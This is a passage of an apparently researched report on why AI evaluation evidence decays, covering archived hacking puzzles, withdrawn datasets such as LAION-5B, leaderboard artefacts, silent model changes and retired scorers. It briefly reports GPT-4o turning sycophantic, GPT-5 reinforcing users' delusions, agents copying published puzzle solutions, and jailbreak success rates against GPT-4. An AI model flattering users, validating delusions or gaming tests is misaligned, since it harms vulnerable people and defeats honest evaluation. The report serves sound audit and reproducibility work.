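Evaluators can preserve a hacking puzzle by saving its target machine as a container image. Shao and colleagues found that the Dockerfiles (build instructions) for older puzzles often required specific outdated software packages, so they stored finished images that testers can load without building anything. These images are on Docker Hub, a public registry, and evaluators who want to be sure of having them later should keep separate copies.

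An image also keeps the target's software unchanged, so a model tested on it in 2026 may be attacking software from 2017 on a single isolated machine, which is a poor stand-in for a company's current network. Old puzzles can become easier too, because contestants publish solutions, and Lee and colleagues found agents copying them.

Websites can be preserved in a similar way with archived copies. Sun and colleagues saved the code and screenshots of arXiv pages and fixed the browser version so that every agent sees the same thing. The copies are faithful because arXiv's server generates its main pages without relying on scripts in the visitor's browser. A site that builds its pages while the visitor uses it would be harder to copy faithfully. Mind2Web also came with cached pages, but Xue and colleagues point out that such copies are incomplete and only let an agent follow the recorded path.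 An agent that takes a different but valid route may need a page that wasn't saved.

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) decided against using frozen pages for their benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*. Their agents have to search the web, and a fixed set of pages would make the search artificially easy. They also rejected the Internet Archive's copies, because the Archive limits how fast agents can request pages and its copies of niche sites are often broken. Instead, they use the live web and try to choose facts that don't change and that several sites report.

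Synthetic websites avoid the problem of copying. In WebForge, AI agents design and build small websites, and another agent checks in a real browser that each task is solvable. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Each site is a set of files that opens without any outside service, so it should work for as long as someone keeps the files and a suitable browser. Yuan and colleagues criticise earlier artificial sites for being too clean, and they add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, but these are only the obstacles the designers thought of. A poor score on such sites would be weak evidence that a model can't cause harm on real ones.

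A versioned task list keeps the realism of live websites but doesn't allow exact reruns. Akkil and colleagues propose that when a task becomes impossible, the maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate every earlier score. That requires task-by-task results from everyone who has ever reported a score. Xue and colleagues promise to replace dead tasks in their 300-task benchmark with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the number of tasks the same, but old and new scores cover partly different tasks, so evaluators need to say which version they used.

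Akkil and colleagues also replace fixed dates with templates, such as "20 days from now", that a script fills in when the test begins. This keeps the difficulty roughly constant, but the evaluation record has to include the dates the script produced. Han suggests storing a time-stamped screenshot with each reference answer. The screenshot lets a later reader see whether the answer was right at the time, although it won't make an old task work again.

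Live hacking contests are the hardest case for later audits. Lee and colleagues recommend them as the main test of hacking ability because the puzzles are new and have no published solutions. The older models they tested solved about 6% of the puzzles in five live contests and 14% of those in NYU CTF Bench, but the team couldn't tell how much of the gap came from differences in difficulty. Each contest lasted about two days, which was too short to repeat the runs often enough for reliable confidence intervals. Once a contest's servers close, an auditor has only the files and transcripts that the evaluators saved during those two days.

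## Withdrawn datasets, changing leaderboards and edited reports

Contest servers usually go offline because nobody has a reason to keep running them. Test data, rankings and reports can also disappear through neglect, but often someone deliberately removes or rewrites them, sometimes rightly. A spare copy protects against neglect, but keeping one after a deliberate withdrawal may be wrong or even illegal.

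### Dead links and decisions not to share

Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, traced the datasets behind 517 papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They found links for 186 datasets, of which 23 (12.4%) were broken. Another 30 datasets were no longer shared, and 47 were proprietary and companies had never meant to release them. Decisions not to share therefore made more than three times as many datasets unavailable as broken links did. Of the 265 datasets in the team's availability count, only 154 (58%) had a working link to the original source.

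*From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 151 collections of software bugs, is closer to AI evaluation because it includes SWE-bench, a widely used test of how well language models repair code. The creators had released 143 of the collections, but 10 of those (7%) had since disappeared. Four had been on institutional web pages that no longer load, two had gone from their hosting service, one depended on a shortened link that had stopped working, and one was lost by accident. The paper doesn't explain the other two.

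Creators had also updated 18 of the datasets after publication, so a later reader was more likely to find an altered dataset than a missing one. Of the 133 datasets still available, 65 contained only text about the bugs, such as a table of links to bug reports on other sites, and those links can also break.

*Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021) lists 31 face datasets that researchers had used to evaluate ways of protecting biometric data. Eight were unavailable, most of them because their owners had withdrawn them, usually for legal reasons.

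None of these surveys covers tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests probably resemble the proprietary and retracted datasets more than the broken links, since developers keep many of them private from the start. If a developer deletes a private test, an auditor can't look for a copy on someone else's server.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit, compiled it for research on image models, and Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data. Although LAION-5B was a training dataset rather than a test, its withdrawal is unusually well documented.

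In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported finding hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material through the dataset. 404 Media put the total at 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. LAION took the dataset down on 19 December. LAION (2023) described the removal as temporary and said data-protection law required the immediate deletion of the illegal material. It had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out, so it had no time to plan the withdrawal.

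The removal also affected other people's work. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel's team wanted anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), a study of how attackers can make image models breach copyright, had already used LAION data. It used another dataset for its further work, partly so that others could reproduce it, but its earlier results still depend on LAION data. A public search tool that let people check whether their pictures were in LAION-5B is also offline, although *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes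 that anyone can still run the tool's code locally.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the takedown. LAION (2024) reports that it found the illegal links without opening them, by comparing hashes of its own images with hashes of known abuse images. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of abuse images, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023 to detect anyone who swapped the image behind a link. It found 2,236 matches, though many of those links were probably dead already.

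LAION then removed far more than 2,236 entries. It dropped about 65 million from one version and 176 million from a stricter one, mostly because a program had rated the images as likely to be unsafe. If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone with the old dataset could have found them by comparing it with the new one. Because millions of other links are missing too, people who still hold the old dataset can use the comparison to delete everything LAION removed without learning which few links lead to abuse.

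The cleaned version is a poor substitute for the original in an audit. Removing 176 million entries from 5.85 billion should leave nearly 5.7 billion, but LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion, almost 150 million fewer. Readers can also open the new version without realising it, because the Hugging Face address that once held the English part of the dataset now leads to LAION's cleaned "research-safe" edition. Links to that address in older papers are therefore affected by content drift. Even a complete copy of the original would contain only links to images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that some of those images may no longer be available, which would make it impossible to rebuild the full dataset.

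### Face datasets that stayed in use

LAION urged everyone with a copy of its withdrawn dataset to delete or clean it. Earlier withdrawals of face datasets suggest that such requests don't work very well.

Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a dataset of videos recorded on its campus, in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers published after that date that used the data. Their larger study of nearly 1,000 papers, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, identifies derivative datasets and models as part of the problem.

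Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million images of 100,000 people, disappeared from the company's website in the same month. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives another reason: the "celebrities" included people who simply had to maintain an online presence. The dataset kept circulating through file-sharing sites and derivatives, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned subset as training data for a 2019 competition, and other researchers used the images to build new datasets to test whether face recognition is fair.

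Use of MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal may have declined over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that used the withdrawn dataset, but found only four in December 2022. That search was by name through Google, so it could easily have missed some.

Not all of this later use was careless. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used the Imperial College version to study how including a person in the training data affects a model's ability to identify them. The answer matters to the people in the dataset, and finding it required a realistic dataset.

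Copies of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M kept spreading after the datasets were withdrawn, and the withdrawals were poorly documented. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of six prominent dataset retractions, three of which, including these two, came with no stated reason. A researcher who found a copy in 2020 might not have known that anything was wrong with it.

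### What to keep after a deletion

Deletion is clearly right for images of child abuse, and there is a strong case for it when people never agreed to be in a dataset. The case is much weaker when a test is merely flawed or out of date. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) defines deprecation as no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models, which doesn't require anyone to destroy it. One of its examples is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, where reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Those questions are a poor test for a new model, but an auditor would need them to work out what an old score meant.

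San Joaquin and colleagues want whoever retires a benchmark to publish a report giving the affected version, the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on interpreting past results. They also want developers to plan for archiving when they create a benchmark, and to allow authorised access later for research on benchmarks and for legal investigations. They suggest that the AI Office could do this in the European Union for tests of dangerous abilities. Longjohn and colleagues recommend keeping the report and the dataset's original description at the permanent identifier where users previously found the data.

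A hash of the benchmark files would be a safer guide to which version a model was tested on than the date of the test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes assuming that a model tested before a benchmark changed was tested on the previous version, but copies don't always follow the official version history. Longjohn and colleagues describe the Iris dataset, a set of flower measurements that students and researchers have used for decades. Several versions with different values circulated under the same name, so the published results aren't necessarily comparable.

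Knowing who has copies also helps. *BabelFake* (2026), a dataset for testing deepfake detectors, contains the faces and voices of participants who may later ask to be removed. Its makers plan to log every recipient and number every release. If a participant withdraws, the makers will delete that person's recordings and everything derived from them, and tell recipients to do the same. The makers acknowledge that they can't take back copies, so the plan relies on recipients obeying the data-use agreement.

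Suppose a developer has to delete five of its 100 hacking tasks because they contain a real company's private data. It can still keep each deleted task's number, a harmless description, a hash, the model's result, and the date and reason for the deletion. An auditor could then calculate the exact score on the other 95 tasks, and if a copy of a deleted task turned up, she could use the hash to check that it matched the original. But she couldn't judge from these records whether the five tasks were fair or whether the scorer had marked them correctly.

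### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models on thousands of benchmarks. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019 and promised to keep it neutral, open and free. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that Meta closed it without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025. Users first saw error messages, and within days the address led to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face.

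The old Papers with Code address had offered 9,327 leaderboards, 5,628 dataset entries and links from 79,817 papers to code. Most of the underlying data survives in a frozen archive on GitHub and a copy on Hugging Face, and the Open Research Knowledge Graph holds some material from around 2021. CodeSOTA, which wants to replace Papers with Code and so has an interest in stressing what was lost, agrees that the data survived. It considers the main loss to be the connections between papers, code, datasets and scores on one site.

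An auditor can use the frozen archive to check a ranking that a report cites from shortly before the closure. The archive is less useful for checking a claim that a model led a leaderboard in, say, March 2022, because the final table may include later results and corrections. The auditor would need a dated copy from that month.

The closure also removed warnings about other datasets. Longjohn and colleagues had praised the site's page for Tiny Images, a withdrawn collection of 80 million pictures, for stating clearly that researchers should no longer use the dataset. Less than a year later, people who followed a link to that page no longer saw the warning.

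In 2026, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team started a new Papers with Code at a different web address. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and checks the results himself, starting with a selection of influential papers. The new leaderboards are a separate record from the old ones but have the same name, so a report that cites "the Papers with Code leaderboard" now needs to include a date and a web address.

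### How a rank can change when the model doesn't

Researchers found gaps in Chatbot Arena's records while the site was still running. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers use millions of these votes to rank the models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on the site between January 2024 and April 2025. The organisers' code listed 47 as deprecated, but the researchers found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles without any notice to the companies that made them. The two groups overlap. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than its competitors. That gives them a motive to find fault, although the gap between the two counts doesn't depend on opinions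 of Cohere's models.

Removing a model from battles can change how the others rank. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A program finds the strengths that best fit all recorded battles. This works well if conditions stay the same, but Arena's prompts have changed. The share written in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

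In an invented example of this effect, three models play 100 battles per pair on early prompts and another 100 per pair on later ones. The models do not change between the two sets.

| Pair | Wins on early prompts | Wins on later prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 | 90 to 10 |
| B against C | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 |

If C takes part throughout, A wins 250 battles and B wins 240. If the organisers retire C after the early prompts, A wins 160 and B wins 180. In each case A and B have played the same opponents equally often, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the one with more wins higher, and retiring C moves B ahead of A.

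Singh and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated four models and removed one halfway through. They chose the win rates themselves, so we can't use the simulation to identify which real models Arena has misranked. They also point out that the method needs a chain of battles connecting all the models. If the retired models were the only link between two groups, we couldn't calculate which group was stronger from the battle results.

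A new scoring rule can have the same effect as a new set of opponents. Suppose two models get three attempts at each of the 100 hacking tasks. Model X solves 30 tasks at least once but only 12 on every attempt, while model Y solves 27 at least once and 20 on every attempt. X ranks first if one success per task is enough, but Y ranks first if every attempt must succeed. The first rule is more cautious for a safety test, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the leaderboard's operator keeps the result of every attempt, anyone can work out both rankings later.

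Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. A later reader can correct for this only if she knows that the other 26 scores existed. The researchers therefore want Arena to publish every submitted score permanently, along with a complete list of the models it removes.

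Arena measures which answers people prefer, so its rankings are of little use for judging how dangerous a model is. But a developer might argue that releasing a new model is safe because it is no better at hacking than models already on the market. To check that claim later, an auditor would need to know which models the developer compared, when it tested them and how it scored them.

### Reports that change after publication

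The revision history of Thiel's report on LAION-5B is unclear. Stanford's library catalogue gives its publication date as 20 December 2023 and lists seven later modifications, six in the first week and one in April 2024. The catalogue doesn't describe them, so a reader can't tell whether someone corrected a finding or fixed a typo in the catalogue entry. 404 Media received the study before publication, so the figures it reported may come from a different version than the one available for download now.

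LAION kept a more useful changelog of its own revision. It lists the date each set of hashes arrived between February and April 2024, who sent it and how many matches it produced. This detail lets a reader find a discrepancy. LAION presents 2,236 as the sum of 1,129, 18 and 1,714, but those numbers add up to 2,861. Probably some links appeared on more than one list and LAION counted them once.

Public scrutiny can also make later reports less informative. Stability AI publicly disclosed that it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data. Its 2024 model card (a short document describing a model) for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes the training data only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that criticism of LAION and of AI developers may explain the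 change.

None of these cases is an edit to a developer's safety report, so we can't use them to estimate how often such edits happen. They do suggest that a reader would need the old text, the new text, the date and a description of the change. Readers would need the same for revised danger thresholds, such as Google's.

Rules meant to keep safety documents accurate could make the loss of evidence worse. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that when the AI Office retires a benchmark, companies selling models in the European Union should have to update their model cards and technical reports by a deadline. This would stop customers from relying on a bad test. But a company that overwrites the old card also removes the public evidence of what it knew when it released the model. It could avoid this by publishing the correction as a new dated version and leaving the old one online with a warning.

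## Repeated tests of the same model name

The model behind a hosted model's name can change even if the evaluation tasks and the report stay the same. Researchers can look for such changes by sending the same questions to the same model name on different dates. They have done this over periods of five weeks to a year, but mostly with questions about arithmetic, opinions or investments rather than dangerous abilities.

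### What sits behind the name

An endpoint's answer depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on the provider's system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message), filters, settings and serving software. Outsiders see only the final text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore can't tell which part is responsible for a given behaviour. If a model stops helping with hacking tasks, the cause may be new weights, a stricter filter or one more sentence in the system prompt.

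*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways an old test result can stop describing what users get. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the same model behind the name. For example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind the name. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

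### Early comparisons of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One task was to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical ability came from a change in how it responded to the prompt. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, but the June version skipped this and called almost every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% when half the numbers are prime. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in the March version to four in the June version. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version got only 59.6% right.

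On a test of 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the checks fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%, so whether GPT-4 seemed to have become worse or better at programming depended on how the answers were scored.

The results closest to a safety evaluation came from 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. With a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. Someone relying on the March figures in June would have underestimated GPT-4's safety and overestimated GPT-3.5's.

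A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some difference between two tests is normal. Chen and colleagues measured this variation with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered as different versions, so it measured how much can change when a general name such as "gpt-4" moves from one snapshot to the next, not whether a snapshot stays fixed. Nobody can repeat the comparison through OpenAI's standard service any more. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the March snapshot of GPT-4 as shut down on 26 March 2026 and gives 23 October 2026 as the June snapshot's shutdown date. But Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' responses, so a reader can still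 rescore the responses.

More recent changes have affected behaviour that matters for safety. In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Results from a test that week would apply only to a version that users had briefly.

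Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change in GPT-5. A second language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas, and talked to the model under test for 20 turns. The team tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with those from August of another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same model name and the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by about the same ratio.

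A difference in the two projects' methods could explain such a reversal, but that is less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. However, fourteen conversations is a small sample, and GPT-5 did the grading.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can point this name at an updated model without renaming it. The paper also criticises both repeat tests for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no change" could mean the test was too small.

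### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini ran a much larger test and did report what it could detect. The models played a venture capitalist who reads a start-up pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch and varied only the founder's name (with matching pronouns) and university. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

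Every name appeared with every university, which gives 216 founder profiles, and each model judged each profile 25 times, or 5,400 calls per pitch. Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026, all with the same pitch. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged that pitch and five others. The total is

$$(4 + 6 + 6 \times 6) \times 5{,}400 = 248{,}400 \text{ calls.}$$

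Facchini measured each bias with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non-elite}}}{s}.$$

A value of 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. Its main results on the original pitch were as follows.

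| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite-education premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage for French names disappeared. Between September and October 2026, by contrast, the elite-education premium hardly changed.

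The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as a separate observation. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differ between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The fall in the elite premium alone is statistically significant if each call counts separately (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects), but not if the 36 names are the unit (p = 0.585). The second test is stricter because it is meant to show whether the result would hold for other names. But it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.18 or more, so it could easily have missed a real fall of 0.10, the size observed.

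Facchini can rule out a change in the prompts, because the saved prompt files from the two Septembers are identical, and a published hash lets others check this. However, the first wave didn't log which model the service reported using. Billing records from 2025 help confirm which models were used for the other three, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the claim that gpt-4.1 produced the 2025 answers rests on the code Facchini ran that day. The answers also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or silently replaced it, and Facchini claims only that the same model name returned different answers.

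The one-year change looks less remarkable beside the results for two other models. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17. The service reported the same model version on both dates. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so we can't tell whether these changes were lasting or ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4.1 was much steadier over the same five weeks, which is some reason to take its one-year change seriously.

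### Biases that outlast the models

The other three models from 2025 were withdrawn within nine months of the first test. On 14 May 2026, the hosting company Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used, though the model may still run elsewhere. Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, on 14 January 2027.

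The successor models also favoured founders from elite universities. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and it remained statistically significant after correction in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October 2026. But the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got any money, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. For DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a year passing.

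Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which holds that how long an audit stays useful depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A bias that many models pick up from similar training data can persist for years. But if the audit covered only one model, a provider that controls the model can make the evidence out of date at any time by changing or retiring it. According to Facchini, auditors can address this by testing a class of models across generations, or providers can do so by keeping versions fixed, giving notice of changes and identifying the model in every response.

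The first remedy would work less well for many safety evaluations. A shared bias may persist from one generation of models to the next, but hacking ability has been rising quickly, so one model's score of 30 out of 100 tasks is weak evidence of how its successor would score. Identifying the model in every response would help with either kind of test.

Facchini developed the theory only after collecting the first two waves of data and describes the results from those waves as a check of consistency, not a confirmation. The study is good evidence that such changes can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do, because it followed one model name over a full year and used one kind of decision.

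### What providers promise

In October 2026, Facchini also reviewed the public documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI. One person, with help from a language model, classified 43 passages. The table compares the notice each company promises before retiring a standard model with what happened to a model in the study.

| Company | Promised notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
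| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

Promised and actual notice can be compared only in the OpenAI and Mistral cases, and in both the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no explanation for this case. However, according to OpenAI's list from November 2026, customers got the full six months' notice for the GPT-5 and o3 snapshots that it will shut down on 11 December.

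The rules can also change. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's published policy was to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews. By mid-November, OpenAI had added image generation models to the three-month group and had just given three months' notice for gpt-image-2.

No contract Facchini reviewed guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation, not its commercial terms. Customers can leave if they don't like a change, but that doesn't help an auditor who needs the old model. Larger customers may have negotiated better terms in private contracts.

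Four of the six companies offer model names that refer to fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Leaving out filters is a serious gap for safety evaluations, because a new filter can change how often a model refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

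### OpenAI's system fingerprints

Some responses from OpenAI's models include a "system fingerprint", a short code that is supposed to identify the configuration that handled the request. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something in the system changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100, using the same account and settings that make answers as repeatable as possible.

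| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

These figures make a single fingerprint almost useless as an alarm. Suppose an evaluator records one code and an auditor compares it with another request from the same two months. If the codes have shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of all responses, the chance that two randomly chosen responses match is

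$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max} \sum_i p_i = p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common code. Even for the steadiest name, the two codes would differ at least 81% of the time.

A changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it may change when a request goes to a different kind of machine or to newer serving software. The same weights could then give the same answers, or answers that differ only trivially. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this variation as noise that any test of a model's identity has to tolerate. A matching fingerprint wouldn't prove that the behaviour was the same either, because a layer that the fingerprint doesn't cover could have changed.

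Large collections of fingerprints are more informative. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, as we would expect if OpenAI was sending requests for gpt-4o to the August version. An evaluator who had saved thousands of fingerprints could work out later which snapshot a general name stood for. But OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

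Auditors can also try to recognise a model by its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method that uses eight specially written questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. Noticing a small change within one version is harder, because the auditor has to separate it from ordinary variation in serving. A provider that knew the questions could adjust a new version to answer them like the old one, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. Stronger proof would need the provider's cooperation, for example through attestation of the model version.

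### When the scorer changes

Many evaluators have also used a hosted scorer, which its provider can change in the same way. One example is Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the "toxicity" of a text from 0 to 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested how much updates to Perspective API affect published results. In April 2023 they resubmitted texts by 37 language models that had been saved by HELM, a large benchmark. The measured share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 places in the ranking changed.

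OpenAI's text-curie-001, for example, went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept its score of 10.1% but fell three places because other models had moved past it. The models had not generated any new text between the two scorings. HELM was only about six months old at the time.

The effect was much larger over a longer period. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether models produce abusive text. Perspective API rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic in 2020 but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. A developer who scored a new model in 2023 and compared the result with an older model's published score could easily have mistaken Perspective API's lower scores for the same text for an improvement in safety.

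Jigsaw told an online group about some updates but said it couldn't announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the models' outputs as well as the scores, and record the date of scoring. They also want benchmark operators to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the operators should rescore every earlier model.

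Nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore with Perspective API after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). After the closure, readers of those papers won't be able to check the scores by resubmitting the texts.

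Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive is a sample of how the scorer behaved in one period, and readers can't use it to score new texts. It contains only identifiers and scores, partly to respect the datasets' licences and access rules. Readers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the models, which would let others run the scorer.

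Toxicity is a minor concern next to help with cyberattacks or pathogens, and a hacking test that checks for a flag doesn't need a service like this. The problem applies more directly to tests that use a hosted language model as the judge. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot that Kirgis and colleagues used to grade their conversations about delusions. Anyone rescoring those conversations afterwards will probably need a different judge. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals platform, which developers could use to run and grade tests.

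Hartmann and colleagues recommend scorers with open weights and clear version numbers. An evaluator can store a copy with the rest of the evaluation record and run it again later. People could then reproduce an old scorer's judgements, though they would still have to check whether those judgements were any good.

### Retired models and preserved weights

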